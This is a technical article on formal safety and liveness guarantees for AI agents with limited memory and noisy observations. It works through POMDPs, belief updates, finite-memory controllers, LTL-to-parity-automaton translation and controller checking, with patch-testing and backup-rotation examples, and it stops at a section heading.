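# Temporal safety and liveness guarantees for AI agents with limited memory and noisy observations

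## The agent, its hidden environment and the kinds of guarantee

A temporal guarantee is a mathematical statement about everything a system does over time, however long it runs. The two basic kinds are safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something never happen, for example that an agent never delete a file before making a backup. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, for example that every request eventually get an answer. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate a liveness property, because the required event might still happen later.

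Both kinds of guarantee are much easier to get when the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, but most agents do not. A robot's sensors have finite precision, and a program cannot read the private variables of the other programs it works with. The agent's memory is also finite, so it cannot keep every observation for ever. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has hidden states, actions with random effects, and observations that only partly reveal the state. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) traces the model to Åström's 1965 work in operations research, and its introduction to artificial intelligence to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra in 1998.

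Researchers study whether a particular agent obeys a rule and whether any agent could. These two questions differ greatly in difficulty.

### The environment as a POMDP

For example, a software agent receives a patch that is equally likely to be good or faulty. It can test the patch any number of times, and each test independently gives the right result 90% of the time. The agent must eventually deploy the patch if it is good and discard it if it is faulty, and neither step is reversible. This problem closely resembles the "tiger problem" of Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them and can listen, with unreliable results, before opening either.

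Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, define a POMDP as a tuple G = (S, A, δ, O, γ, s₀), where

- S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions;
- δ is the transition function, with δ(s, a)(s′) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- O is a finite set of observations, and γ assigns one observation to each state;
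- s₀ is the initial state.

A run is an infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … in which every transition has positive probability. The agent sees only its own actions and γ(s₀), γ(s₁), γ(s₂), ….

In this definition γ is an ordinary function, so a state always produces the same observation and there is apparently no room for a noisy sensor. The gap is only apparent, and Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, show how to close it. Suppose that a sensor gives reading z with probability Z(s′, a)(z) once action a has led to state s′. Put the last reading into the state, so that a state of the new model is a pair (s, z). The new transition function is

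δ′((s, z), a)((s′, z′)) = δ(s, a)(s′) · Z(s′, a)(z′),

and the observation of (s, z) is simply z. The randomness of the sensor has moved into the transitions.

In the patch example, six states pair the patch's quality (good or faulty) with the latest test result z (pass, fail, or blank before the first test). A test in state (good, z) leads to (good, pass) with probability 0.9 and to (good, fail) with probability 0.1, whatever z is. For a faulty patch, the probabilities are reversed. The agent can tell a pass from a fail, but it can't distinguish (good, pass) from (faulty, pass). Four end states record whether the agent deployed or discarded a good or a faulty patch. A start state, which leads to a good or a faulty patch with probability ½ each, brings the total to eleven.

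The encoding multiplies the number of states by the number of readings, which is a modest increase. Some authors instead keep a probabilistic observation function, as in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026). Belly and colleagues attach signals to transitions, and note that this model and the one with state observations can be converted into each other with polynomial overhead. Results therefore usually carry over from one convention to another.

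### Belief and belief support

Since the agent cannot see the state, the most it can have is a probability distribution over states, given everything it has observed and done so far. This distribution is the belief. Bayes' rule updates it after each step. If the belief was b, the agent took action a and the new reading is z, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a)(z) · Σₛ δ(s, a)(s′) · b(s) / N,

where N is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: carry the old belief forward through the transition probabilities, weight each state by how well it accounts for the reading, and rescale.

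The patch never changes, so the agent only has to reweight its belief after each test result. A good patch is nine times as likely to pass as a faulty one (0.9 against 0.1), so each pass multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 9, and each fail divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, one pass gives 9 to 1, or 90%, and two passes give 81 to 1, or 98.8%. A pass and a fail, in either order, return the odds to even. The belief depends only on the number of passes minus the number of fails, so the agent can store that single number instead of the full history of results.

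The belief support is cruder. It is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability, and its update involves no probabilities at all. From a support B, after action a and observation o, the new support is

B′ = (⋃ over s in B of Supp δ(s, a)) ∩ γ⁻¹(o),

that is, every state that some state in B could have led to, minus those that do not fit the observation. Readers of the literature should beware of a clash of names here: the 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, like a good many others, uses "belief" for this set.

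Supports are attractive because a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 of them, whereas the possible beliefs form a continuum. For some requirements, only the support matters. Zhou and colleagues rely on the fact that if a controller can visit a target set infinitely often with probability 1 from one belief, the same is true of every belief with the same support.

But supports also discard information, and the patch test is close to the worst case. Either kind of patch can produce any test result, so "faulty" never drops out of the support. After a thousand passes in a row, the belief puts nearly all its probability on "good", but the support still contains both possibilities.

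*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives a four-state example in which tracking only the support, the set of states the system could be in, leads to a wrong answer. From state 0 the system moves at random to state 1 or state 2, which look the same. State 2 is safe and the system never leaves it, but from state 1 it can move to the unsafe state 3. The system therefore has a positive chance of staying safe for ever. In a chain built only from supports, however, {1, 2} leads either back to {1, 2} or to {3}, so the chain eventually reaches {3} with probability 1. The support {1, 2} doesn't record whether the system is already in state 2, from which it can't reach state 3.

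### The controller

A controller is the rule by which the agent picks actions from its past observations and actions. In full generality it is a function from every finite history to a probability distribution over actions, and since histories grow without limit, such a function may need unlimited memory. A finite-memory controller is a machine with four parts:

- a finite set M of memory states;
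- an initial memory state m₀;
- an action rule σₙ, which gives for each memory state a probability distribution over actions;
- an update rule σᵤ, which gives the next memory state (possibly at random) from the current one, the new observation and the action just taken.

In each cycle, the controller draws an action from σₙ(m), then the environment moves to a new state s′ and shows γ(s′), and finally the update rule turns m into the next memory state.

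When the agent can observe the full state, a controller that looks only at the current state is enough for every parity requirement, the general form in which the field writes rules over time. Chatterjee and colleagues noted in 2009 that under partial observation, memory is necessary even for the simplest safety rules and for reaching a target.

For the patch the obvious controller is a counter. It starts at 0, adds one for a pass, subtracts one for a fail, deploys at +k and discards at −k. The memory states are the integers from −k to +k, so there are 2k + 1 of them. (In the version of the definition that Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games*, use, the action may also depend on the current observation. The controller can then act on the decisive test directly without first storing it, and 2k − 1 memory states are enough. Small differences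 between published memory counts sometimes come from this.)

### How often the counter is wrong

Once the controller is settled, no choices remain, and the POMDP and the controller together form an ordinary Markov chain whose states are pairs (s, m). The chance of moving from (s, m) to (s′, m′) is

Σₐ σₙ(m)(a) · δ(s, a)(s′) · σᵤ(m, γ(s′), a)(m′),

which multiplies the chance of each action, the chance of the state it leads to and the chance of the memory update, and adds up over actions. For the patch the chain splits into two separate random walks on the counter, one for a good patch and one for a faulty patch.

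Take the good patch. The counter goes up with probability p = 0.9 and down with probability q = 0.1, and the agent errs if it hits −k before +k. This is the old problem of the gambler's ruin, for which Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, gives the derivation. Write Pᵢ for the chance of reaching the top from height i. Looking one step ahead, Pᵢ = p·Pᵢ₊₁ + q·Pᵢ₋₁, and since p + q = 1 this rearranges to

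Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ = (q/p)(Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁).

Each step up the ladder therefore improves the chances by q/p times as much as the step before. The improvements form a geometric series, and adding them up gives the probability of hitting +a before −b:

(1 − (q/p)ᵇ) / (1 − (q/p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ).

Now put a = b = k. The denominator factors into (1 − (q/p)ᵏ)(1 + (q/p)ᵏ), the first factor cancels, and the chance of a correct decision is 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵏ). With q/p = 1/9, the chance of an error is

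1/(1 + 9ᵏ).

By symmetry, the figure is the same for the faulty patch. It is easier to calculate from the belief. When the counter is at +k, the odds that the patch is good are 9ᵏ to 1, so the probability that it is faulty is 1/(1 + 9ᵏ).

| k | Memory states | Error | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.14% | 3.7 |

The middle row is easy to check by hand. With k = 2 and a good patch, two tests in a row both pass with probability 0.81, both fail with probability 0.01, or give one pass and one failure, which returns the counter to 0. Only the first two outcomes end the process, so the error probability is 0.01/0.82, or 1 in 82.

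*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule with a language model. Its system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves. For each move, MAKER samples answers from the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The paper assumes for simplicity that the correct move has only one wrong rival, and its formula for the chance of picking the correct move is then the one above. If each vote were right 90% of the time, k = 8 would leave about a 2.4% chance of any error in the whole million moves. This calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which is partly why MAKER also discards replies whose form suggests that several of them may be going wrong together.

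Is the counter the best use of its memory? It is not. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, restate a classic result by Hellman and Cover on machines that read an endless stream of noisy samples and name, after each one, which of two hypotheses they currently favour. The lowest long-run error for a machine with N states, whose rules do not change over time but may involve chance, is

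1/(1 + √(γ_HC^(N−1))),

where γ_HC multiplies the strongest evidence a single sample can give for one hypothesis by the strongest it can give for the other. For the patch test that is 9 × 9 = 81, so the floor is 1/(1 + 9^(N−1)). With three states it comes to 1.2%, against 10% for the three-state counter.

The comparison is a little unfair to the counter, because Hellman and Cover's machine can keep revising its verdict forever, while a deployment is final. The error floor still applies to the patch agent, because an agent that decides once is a machine whose verdict has stopped changing. So with any fixed amount of memory, some minimum error remains however the agent is designed.

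The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains Hellman and Cover's trick, which is to keep the machine most of the time in its extreme states, where it is least likely to be wrong. A patch agent with five memory states can do this by using three for counting and two for the final decisions. At the top count, a further pass triggers deployment only with some tiny probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Fails at the bottom count trigger discarding in the same way. With a good patch, the counter spends 81 times as long at the top as at the bottom, and a pass is nine times as likely as a fail, so the odds of a correct decision approach 729 to 1. That is an error of about 0.14%, compared with 1.2% for the plain counter with the same five states, but the agent now needs a great many tests. If the rules may change with time, three states are enough to make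 the error as small as one likes, but the machine then needs a clock that never repeats, which amounts to unlimited memory.

### Five kinds of guarantee

So far, "the agent succeeds" has meant that it succeeds with probability close to 1. Researchers distinguish several strengths of success, and the answers to the main questions depend on which one is used. The table applies each strength to the full patch requirement.

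| Kind | What it demands | Patch test |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | One controller under which every possible run succeeds | No |
| Almost-sure | One controller that succeeds with probability exactly 1 | No |
| Limit-sure | For every ε above zero, some controller that fails with probability at most ε | Yes |
| Quantitative | Some controller that succeeds with probability at least λ, for a chosen λ between 0 and 1 | Yes, for every such λ |
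| Positive | Some controller that succeeds with probability above zero | Yes |

Sure and almost-sure guarantees differ only on runs that are possible but have probability zero. For example, when k = 2, the agent using the counter never decides if the results go pass, fail, pass, fail forever. The model allows this sequence, so the counter does not surely reach a decision. But the sequence has probability zero, and the counter reaches a decision almost surely.

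A safety property that holds with probability one also holds on every possible run. Any violation happens at some finite moment, and every finite history that can occur has positive probability, so a possible violation would have positive probability too.

Almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees differ in the order of their quantifiers. An almost-sure guarantee requires a single controller that succeeds with probability 1. A limit-sure guarantee lets the controller depend on the allowed error, and no single controller has to work for every error above zero. In the patch test, for example, a large enough k brings the error below any given positive bound. For a bound of one in a million, k = 7 is enough, with fifteen memory states.

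However, no controller can reduce the error to zero. If a controller sometimes deploys good patches, there is some finite sequence of n test results after which it deploys with positive probability. A faulty patch can produce the same sequence with probability at least 1/10ⁿ. The controller then has the same information and behaves the same way, so it sometimes deploys faulty patches too. A controller that never deploys avoids this but fails on every good patch. The argument places no limit on memory, so it also applies to an agent with a perfect record of every test it ran.

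The guarantee an agent can achieve depends on which clauses the requirement includes. Suppose the agent must never deploy a faulty patch, never discard a good patch, and eventually decide. If any one clause is omitted, a useless agent can satisfy the other two surely. It can deploy everything if the first is missing, discard everything if the second is missing, or test forever if the third is missing. With all three clauses, the agent has to rely on its noisy test, and the best available guarantee falls from sure to limit-sure.

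### Checking a controller and asking whether one exists

The formula 1/(1 + 9ᵏ) gives the error of one controller at a time. Someone who needs 99% reliability can check the counter with k = 2, find that it reaches 98.8%, and reject it. That result doesn't show whether another controller could meet the requirement. The counter with k = 3 meets it, with 99.86% reliability. Checking a controller means analyzing a single finite Markov chain, whose number of states is at most the number of environment states times the number of controller states.

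The claim that no controller succeeds with probability 1 covers every controller, including those with unlimited memory, so checking individual controllers could not have proved it. The proof required an argument about what any controller can do with ambiguous evidence. For the patch, that argument is short. Ideally, an algorithm would take any POMDP and any requirement and report whether a suitable controller exists.

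How realistic that hope is depends on the kind of guarantee, and two terms from complexity theory describe the difficulty. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if an algorithm can solve it in time exponential in the size of the input and it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved in such time. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems, so large instances can take too long to solve even with a correct algorithm. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs.

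Even for the simple requirement of reaching a target state, some questions are decidable and others are not. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists the known results for general POMDPs: deciding whether some controller reaches the target almost surely is EXPTIME-complete, while deciding whether the target is reachable limit-surely is undecidable. The patch test is a reachability problem, since the agent has to reach one of the two end states that stand for a correct decision. A few lines of algebra settled the limit-sure question for the patch test, but undecidability means that no single procedure can settle it for every POMDP.

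## Writing a requirement over time as a parity condition

An algorithm that accepts any POMDP and any requirement needs every requirement in the same format. People usually write requirements in English or in a temporal logic, while most results about POMDPs concern parity conditions, which assign each state a whole number and depend on which numbers appear infinitely often. A finite automaton connects the two by following the run step by step and recording the requirement's current status.

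An agent that manages backups rotates them by replacing the old copy with the new one and starting to write the next. It must never rotate before the new copy is complete, because that would leave no usable copy. It must also rotate again and again, because otherwise its only good copy gets more and more out of date.

### The safety part and the liveness part

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set P of infinite runs. A system has the property if all its runs are in P. A run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P, and a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P.

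The backup requirement is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Once an agent rotates an incomplete backup, nothing it does later can repair the violation, so the requirement isn't a liveness property. It isn't a safety property either, because an agent that never rotates also breaks it, even though the agent could still start at any moment.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let C be the set of runs whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. C is a safety property, and it contains P. Let L consist of P together with all runs outside C. The runs in both C and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie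 outside C and are therefore in L.

For the backups, C is "never rotate an incomplete backup". L is slightly weaker than "rotate again and again", because it also contains every run that has already lost data. C excludes those runs, so they don't change the intersection.

The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing until the required event happens and that cannot decrease forever. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) also separate the two parts when they plan paths through a graph. They first remove the moves that would break the safety part, then handle liveness in the remaining graph.

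### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in the 1970s to describe how programs behave over time. Its smallest formulas are atoms, facts that are true or false at each step, such as "rotate" or "complete". The usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) combine them, and temporal operators refer to later steps. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) defines the operators as follows.

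| Formula | Holds at step t if |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at step t + 1 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some step r ≥ t, and φ holds at every step from t to r − 1 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some step r ≥ t |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at every step r ≥ t |
| φ W ψ ("weak until") | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at every step from t on |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The rule "never do x before y" is written (¬x) W y, which allows y never to happen. Replacing W with U also requires y to happen eventually, which adds a liveness part.

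Some versions of LTL also have operators for the past, such as O φ, "φ has held at least once so far". The same rule can then be written G(x → O y), which many people find more natural. Lidell and Piterman note that past operators do not add to what LTL can express but can make a formula exponentially shorter.

Two combinations matter more than the rest. GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often, since at every step there is still a later one where it holds. FG φ means that from some step on, φ always holds. The backup requirement is

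G(rotate → complete) ∧ GF rotate.

Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, call the first kind of requirement recurrence and the second persistence. They build on a theorem that every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of recurrence and persistence formulas using only "and", "or" and "not". So a format that can handle both kinds and their combinations can handle all of LTL.

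### Priorities

A parity condition does this by giving each state a single number, called its priority. A run succeeds if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, so priorities that occur only finitely often don't count. Chatterjee and colleagues give the following priorities for the two basic conditions, and treat reaching a target and staying safe as special cases. T is the set of target states or, for safety, the set of safe states.

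| Requirement | LTL | Priority in T | Priority outside T | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability: visit T at least once | F T | 0 | 1 | The run never leaves T once it is there |
| Safety: never leave T | G T | 0 | 1 | The run never returns to T once it has left |
| Büchi: visit T infinitely often | GF T | 0 | 1 | None |
| coBüchi: leave T only finitely often | FG T | 2 | 1 | None |

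In the coBüchi row, a run that is outside T infinitely often visits priority 1 infinitely often, and it fails because 1 is odd and smaller than 2. A run that is outside T only finitely often eventually visits only priority 2, so it succeeds.

Three priorities are enough to express the requirement that if requests keep coming, answers must keep coming too. Answers get priority 0, requests priority 1 and all other states priority 2. If answers recur, the smallest recurring priority is 0 and the run succeeds, whether or not requests recur. If requests recur but answers don't, it is 1 and the run fails. If both stop, it is 2 and the run succeeds, because the requirement applies only when requests keep coming.

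Papers use different conventions, so it helps to check which one a paper follows. Avni and colleagues, for example, use the largest recurring priority to determine whether a run satisfies the condition, so they assign priority 2 to the states that must be visited infinitely often and priority 1 to the others.

### The backup requirement as an automaton

Priorities are assigned to states, but whether an agent has ever rotated an incomplete backup depends on its history. A deterministic parity automaton records the relevant history in its state. It has finitely many states, including one start state, and each state has a priority. At each step it reads which atoms are true, and that input and its current state determine its next state.

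Three states are enough for the backups. The automaton starts in "running".

| State | Priority | After no rotation | After rotating a complete backup | After rotating an incomplete backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1 | Running | Just rotated | Data lost |
| Just rotated | 0 | Running | Just rotated | Data lost |
| Data lost | 1 | Data lost | Data lost | Data lost |

If an agent keeps rotating backups forever and rotates only complete ones, the automaton returns to "just rotated" infinitely often, so the smallest recurring priority is 0 and the run succeeds. If the agent stops rotating for good, the automaton stays in "running", where the priority is 1. If the agent ever rotates too early, the automaton stays in "data lost", where the priority is also 1. The parity condition does not distinguish these failures, though only the early rotation is visible at a definite moment.

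The table also shows the split into safety and liveness. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives a recipe for deterministic Büchi automata, which accept a run if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often. Here the only accepting state is "just rotated". The automaton for the safety part keeps only the states from which the original can reach an accepting state, and makes them all accepting. This removes "data lost", so the new automaton rejects a run only when it tries to go there. The automaton for the liveness part keeps the same states but leaves the original accepting states unchanged, and it sends each missing move to a new accepting state that the run never leaves. This automaton accepts runs that rotate forever and runs that have already lost data, which is exactly the set L from the general proof.

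### The product with the POMDP

The automaton now has to run alongside the environment. Let L(s, a) be the set of atoms that are true when the agent takes action a in hidden state s, and let next(q, L(s, a)) be the automaton's move from state q on reading them. The product is a new POMDP whose states are pairs (s, q), with

δ×((s, q), a)((s′, q′)) = δ(s, a)(s′) if q′ = next(q, L(s, a)), and 0 otherwise.

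The product state (s, q) still has observation γ(s), and it has the same priority as q. The number of product states is at most the number of environment states times the number of automaton states.

Suppose the environment has two hidden states, "writing" and "complete", and the agent can wait or rotate. In each step that the agent waits, the backup finishes with some fixed probability. Rotating always starts a new backup, which returns the environment to "writing". The run can therefore reach every one of the six pairs except (complete, just rotated).

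When the automaton is deterministic, each run of the environment produces one run of the automaton, and the environment's run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton's run satisfies the parity condition. The agent sees the same observations and has the same actions as before, so every controller for the original POMDP is also a controller for the product and succeeds with the same probability. Questions about LTL formulas on a POMDP therefore become questions about parity conditions on a somewhat larger POMDP.

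### When the agent can't tell which automaton state it is in

The agent may not see the automaton's state. If "complete" is hidden, so is the difference between "just rotated" and "data lost". Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the backup is complete, and rotates. Its belief over the product then puts 0.9 on (writing, just rotated) and 0.1 on (writing, data lost). The environment behaves the same in both cases afterward, with the next backup being written, finishing and waiting for the next rotation. Without other information, the possibility that the agent has already lost data stays in the belief support forever.

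Some requirements avoid this problem. Chatterjee and colleagues call a requirement visible if any two runs with the same observations either both satisfy it or both violate it. The backup requirement is visible if the backup program reliably reports when it has finished. The agent can then run the automaton in its own memory, which multiplies the number of memory states by at most three. If the progress report is unreliable, the first clause depends on a fact the agent cannot observe. The second clause depends on whether the agent is rotating, which it can always see.

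Visible requirements are easier to monitor, but finding a controller for them is just as hard in the worst case. All the hardness and undecidability results that Chatterjee and colleagues collect for POMDPs already hold for visible requirements.

### The size of the automaton

The backup formula is short and its automaton has only three states, but other formulas can need much larger automata. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) states that, in the worst case, the automaton is exponentially larger than the formula if it is nondeterministic, meaning it may choose between several moves, and double-exponentially larger if it is deterministic.

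The two exponentials come, roughly, from what each automaton has to track. A nondeterministic automaton can track one set of subformulas that still have to come true, and a formula with n subformulas has 2ⁿ such sets. A deterministic automaton can't choose one set, so it has to track all the sets that are still possible, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) collections of them. That is 256 collections for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5.

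*From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) describes a translation that produces at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, where O(n) means at most a constant times n. No translation can improve on this order of growth in the worst case. Lidell and Piterman reach the same bound for formulas with past operators. Their construction builds states only when a run needs them, so a program may never have to build the whole automaton.

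The best-performing tools for the related problem of building a controller from an LTL formula, among them Strix and SemML, first rewrite the formula into recurrence and persistence parts. Weinhuber and colleagues explain why this does not add a third exponential, even though the rewritten formula can be exponentially long. There are 2^O(n) parts, each with an automaton of up to 2^(2^O(n)) states, and running them side by side multiplies the numbers of states:

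(2^(2^O(n)))^(2^O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n) · 2^O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n)).

The extra factor disappears into the inner exponent.

### Why automata that guess are risky

Using a nondeterministic automaton would save one exponential over these sizes, but in a product the controller would have to make the automaton's choices as the run unfolds. The automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices leads to success, and the right choices can depend on what happens later in the run.

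*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Its automaton accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, but it has to predict each letter before reading it. When a fair coin picks the letters, the true probability of success is 1, but the probability that every prediction is correct is 0. A guessing automaton can therefore understate a controller's probability of success, but it never overstates it.

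A milder kind of nondeterministic automaton, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, becomes deterministic once it enters the part that contains its accepting states. For FG b, "from some step on, always b", it can wait any number of steps before jumping to a state where it can stay only while b holds. Hahn and colleagues explain that the usual constructions of this kind give the correct probability when the agent sees the full state. That guarantee no longer applies under partial observation.

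Consider a hidden process that starts in state A, moves to state B with probability ½ at each step, and then stays in B forever. It satisfies "eventually always B" with probability 1, whatever the agent does. Now suppose an agent that sees nothing controls the automaton's jump. If it jumps after n steps, the process is still in A with probability 1/2ⁿ, in which case the run fails. If it never jumps, the run certainly fails. Choosing the moment at random doesn't help, because every possible moment carries some risk. The requirement therefore holds almost surely in the original process but only limit-surely in the product.

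The loss can be much larger. Suppose a hidden coin toss at the start makes either a or b true forever, and the requirement is FG a ∨ FG b. Every run satisfies this requirement, but if the automaton has one checking state for a and another for b, an agent that can't see the result of the toss must pick one of them and is right half the time.

Zhou and colleagues use limit-deterministic automata for POMDPs and state that the maximum probability of success carries over to the product. The coin example shows that this depends on the automaton if the controller has to choose the jump from what it has observed. Having to guess the jump can only lower the probability of success in the product, so a controller that succeeds there also succeeds in the original POMDP. But the product may have no suitable controller even when the original POMDP has one.

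A deterministic parity automaton doesn't need to guess. For "eventually always B" it needs two states. It enters the state with priority 2 when it reads B and the state with priority 1 when it reads A. In the hidden process, with probability 1, it visits only the priority-2 state from some moment on, and the agent never has to identify that moment. A deterministic Büchi automaton can't recognise this requirement, so the extra priorities are necessary.

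### What parity conditions can't express

Parity automata can express all omega-regular properties, a somewhat larger class than the properties LTL can express. For example, no LTL formula over the same atoms expresses the rule "rotate on every second step, and do anything in between", but an automaton can check it by tracking only whether the step is odd or even.

Neither can count without a limit. Suppose an agent may never delete more snapshots than it has made. An automaton with N states must, for some i < j ≤ N, be in the same state after the agent makes i snapshots as after it makes j. If the agent then deletes j snapshots and does nothing forever, it breaks the rule if it made i snapshots but not if it made j. The automaton, however, accepts both sequences or rejects both. It can enforce a fixed limit such as "at most three refunds", since it can have a state for each count. In practice,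 engineers often keep the count elsewhere. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) stores running totals in separate counters, and its formulas contain only atoms such as "the number of calls is at most N".

A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense also can't compare runs, because each run satisfies or violates it independently of other runs. It is reasonable to require that an agent's public log not depend on the secret key, but finding a violation means comparing two runs with different keys, since either log might be acceptable alone. For a similar reason, LTL can require that an action happen only when its precondition holds, but it can't require that the action be possible whenever the precondition holds. De Giacomo and Vardi explain in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that such formulas describe the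 runs that happen, not those that merely could have happened.

Requiring that something happen "eventually" or "again and again" sets no deadline. Avni and colleagues construct a controller that heads for its target only at certain moments, each twice as late as the one before. The visits become exponentially rare, but there are infinitely many of them, so the controller satisfies its Büchi condition. A backup agent could do the same and let its last good copy become years old.

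If the gap between rotations matters, the requirement has to set a numerical limit on it. For example, a formula with nested "next" operators can require a rotation in any seven consecutive steps. The automaton then counts the steps since the last rotation and needs eight states instead of three. The requirement is also now a safety property, because seven consecutive steps without a rotation are a visible violation that no later step can repair.

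### Requirements on runs that end

Many agents work on a task and then stop, so it seems natural to interpret their LTL requirements over finite runs. De Giacomo and Vardi study this version, LTLf, in which "always" means at every step through the last and "eventually" means at or before the last step. Some formulas written the same way in LTL and LTLf have completely different meanings.

GF rotate is one of these. On a finite run, it requires that at every step, including the last, the agent rotate then or later. No step follows the last, so the formula holds exactly when the agent rotates at the last step. An agent that rotates every night for a year and then waits one step before shutting down violates the formula, while an agent that rotates only at the last step satisfies it. FG rotate has the same meaning on finite runs, so recurrence and persistence are equivalent there.

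Other requirements become impossible to satisfy on finite runs. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, consider four requirements together: a happens at some point, b follows every a, a follows every b, and a and b never happen at the same time. An infinite run can satisfy all four by alternating between a and b, but a finite run cannot, because whichever happens last is not followed by the other.

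Most everyday rules keep their meaning when finite runs are extended to infinite ones. De Giacomo and colleagues checked 18 standard patterns from business process modelling, extending each finite run by repeating an "end" event forever, with all other atoms false. All but one of the patterns, including "b only after a" and "every a leads to a later b", had the same truth value on the finite run and on its infinite extension. The exception was a rule that b must not come directly after a. On finite runs, its formula also unintentionally forbade a as the last step.

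For finite runs, an ordinary finite automaton is enough. It accepts or rejects a run according to its state at the end, and programs can shrink it to a unique smallest form, though its size can still be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Xiao and colleagues use such automata to monitor the tool calls of language-model agents.

Weinhuber and colleagues translate LTL into a logic called LTLf+, which applies finite-run formulas to the beginnings of an infinite run. A formula can be required to hold for at least one beginning, every beginning, infinitely many beginnings, or all but finitely many. In this logic, the backup requirement is that no beginning contains the rotation of an incomplete backup and infinitely many beginnings end with a rotation.

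## Checking one given controller

An algorithm can always determine whether a given finite-memory controller meets a requirement written as priorities on a POMDP, because the controller and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain. The agent's limited view may make the controller worse, but it doesn't make the check harder, since the checker works from the model and can follow the hidden state.

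### The chain

Running the controller in the product POMDP gives a Markov chain in the same way as for the patch counter, with δ× replacing δ in the transition formula. Each state of the chain is a triple (s, q, m), made up of a product state (s, q) and a memory state m. If S is the set of product states, the chain has at most |S| · |M| states.

### The recurrent-class test

A recurrent class is a set of pairs that the chain never leaves once inside, and in which every pair can be reached from every other. Chatterjee and colleagues base their test for parity conditions on two facts about finite chains.

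First, the chain enters some recurrent class with probability 1. If the chain has n pairs, then from every pair some path reaches a recurrent class in at most n steps. Let p be the smallest probability, over all starting pairs, of entering a recurrent class within n steps. Since p is above zero, the probability of still being outside every recurrent class after j·n steps is at most (1 − p)ʲ, which shrinks to zero as j grows.

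Second, once the chain is in a class, it visits every pair in that class infinitely often with probability 1, by much the same argument. The smallest priority that recurs is therefore the smallest in the class.

So the controller succeeds with probability 1 if the smallest priority is even in every class that the chain can reach from its start. If it is odd in all of them, the controller fails with probability 1. If some are even and some odd, the probability of success is the probability of ending up in an even one. Let x(v) be the chance of success from pair v. It is 1 in the even classes and 0 in the odd ones, and for every other pair

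x(v) = Σ over w of P(v, w) · x(w),

where P(v, w) is the chance of moving from v to w. These linear equations have exactly one solution.

For the patch counter, a correct decision leads to an end state with priority 0, and a wrong decision leads to one with priority 1. These equations are the same gambler's-ruin equations that gave the counter's error.

### What each step costs

Let n = |S| · |M|, and let t be the number of transitions with positive probability, which is at most n².

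| Step | Work, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| List the pairs that the chain can reach, with their transitions | (n + t) times the number of actions |
| Find the recurrent classes | n + t |
| Find the smallest priority in each class | n |
| Solve the linear equations, if the classes differ | at most n³ |

The whole check therefore takes polynomial time. By contrast, finding a controller that stays safe with more than a given probability is undecidable (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*).

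The first three steps use only the graph of possible transitions, so they answer the almost-sure question without any arithmetic on probabilities. If the engineer estimated a probability as 0.5 and it is really 0.4, the answer stays the same, but it can change if the model leaves out a transition that can happen.

### A backup agent that waits a fixed time

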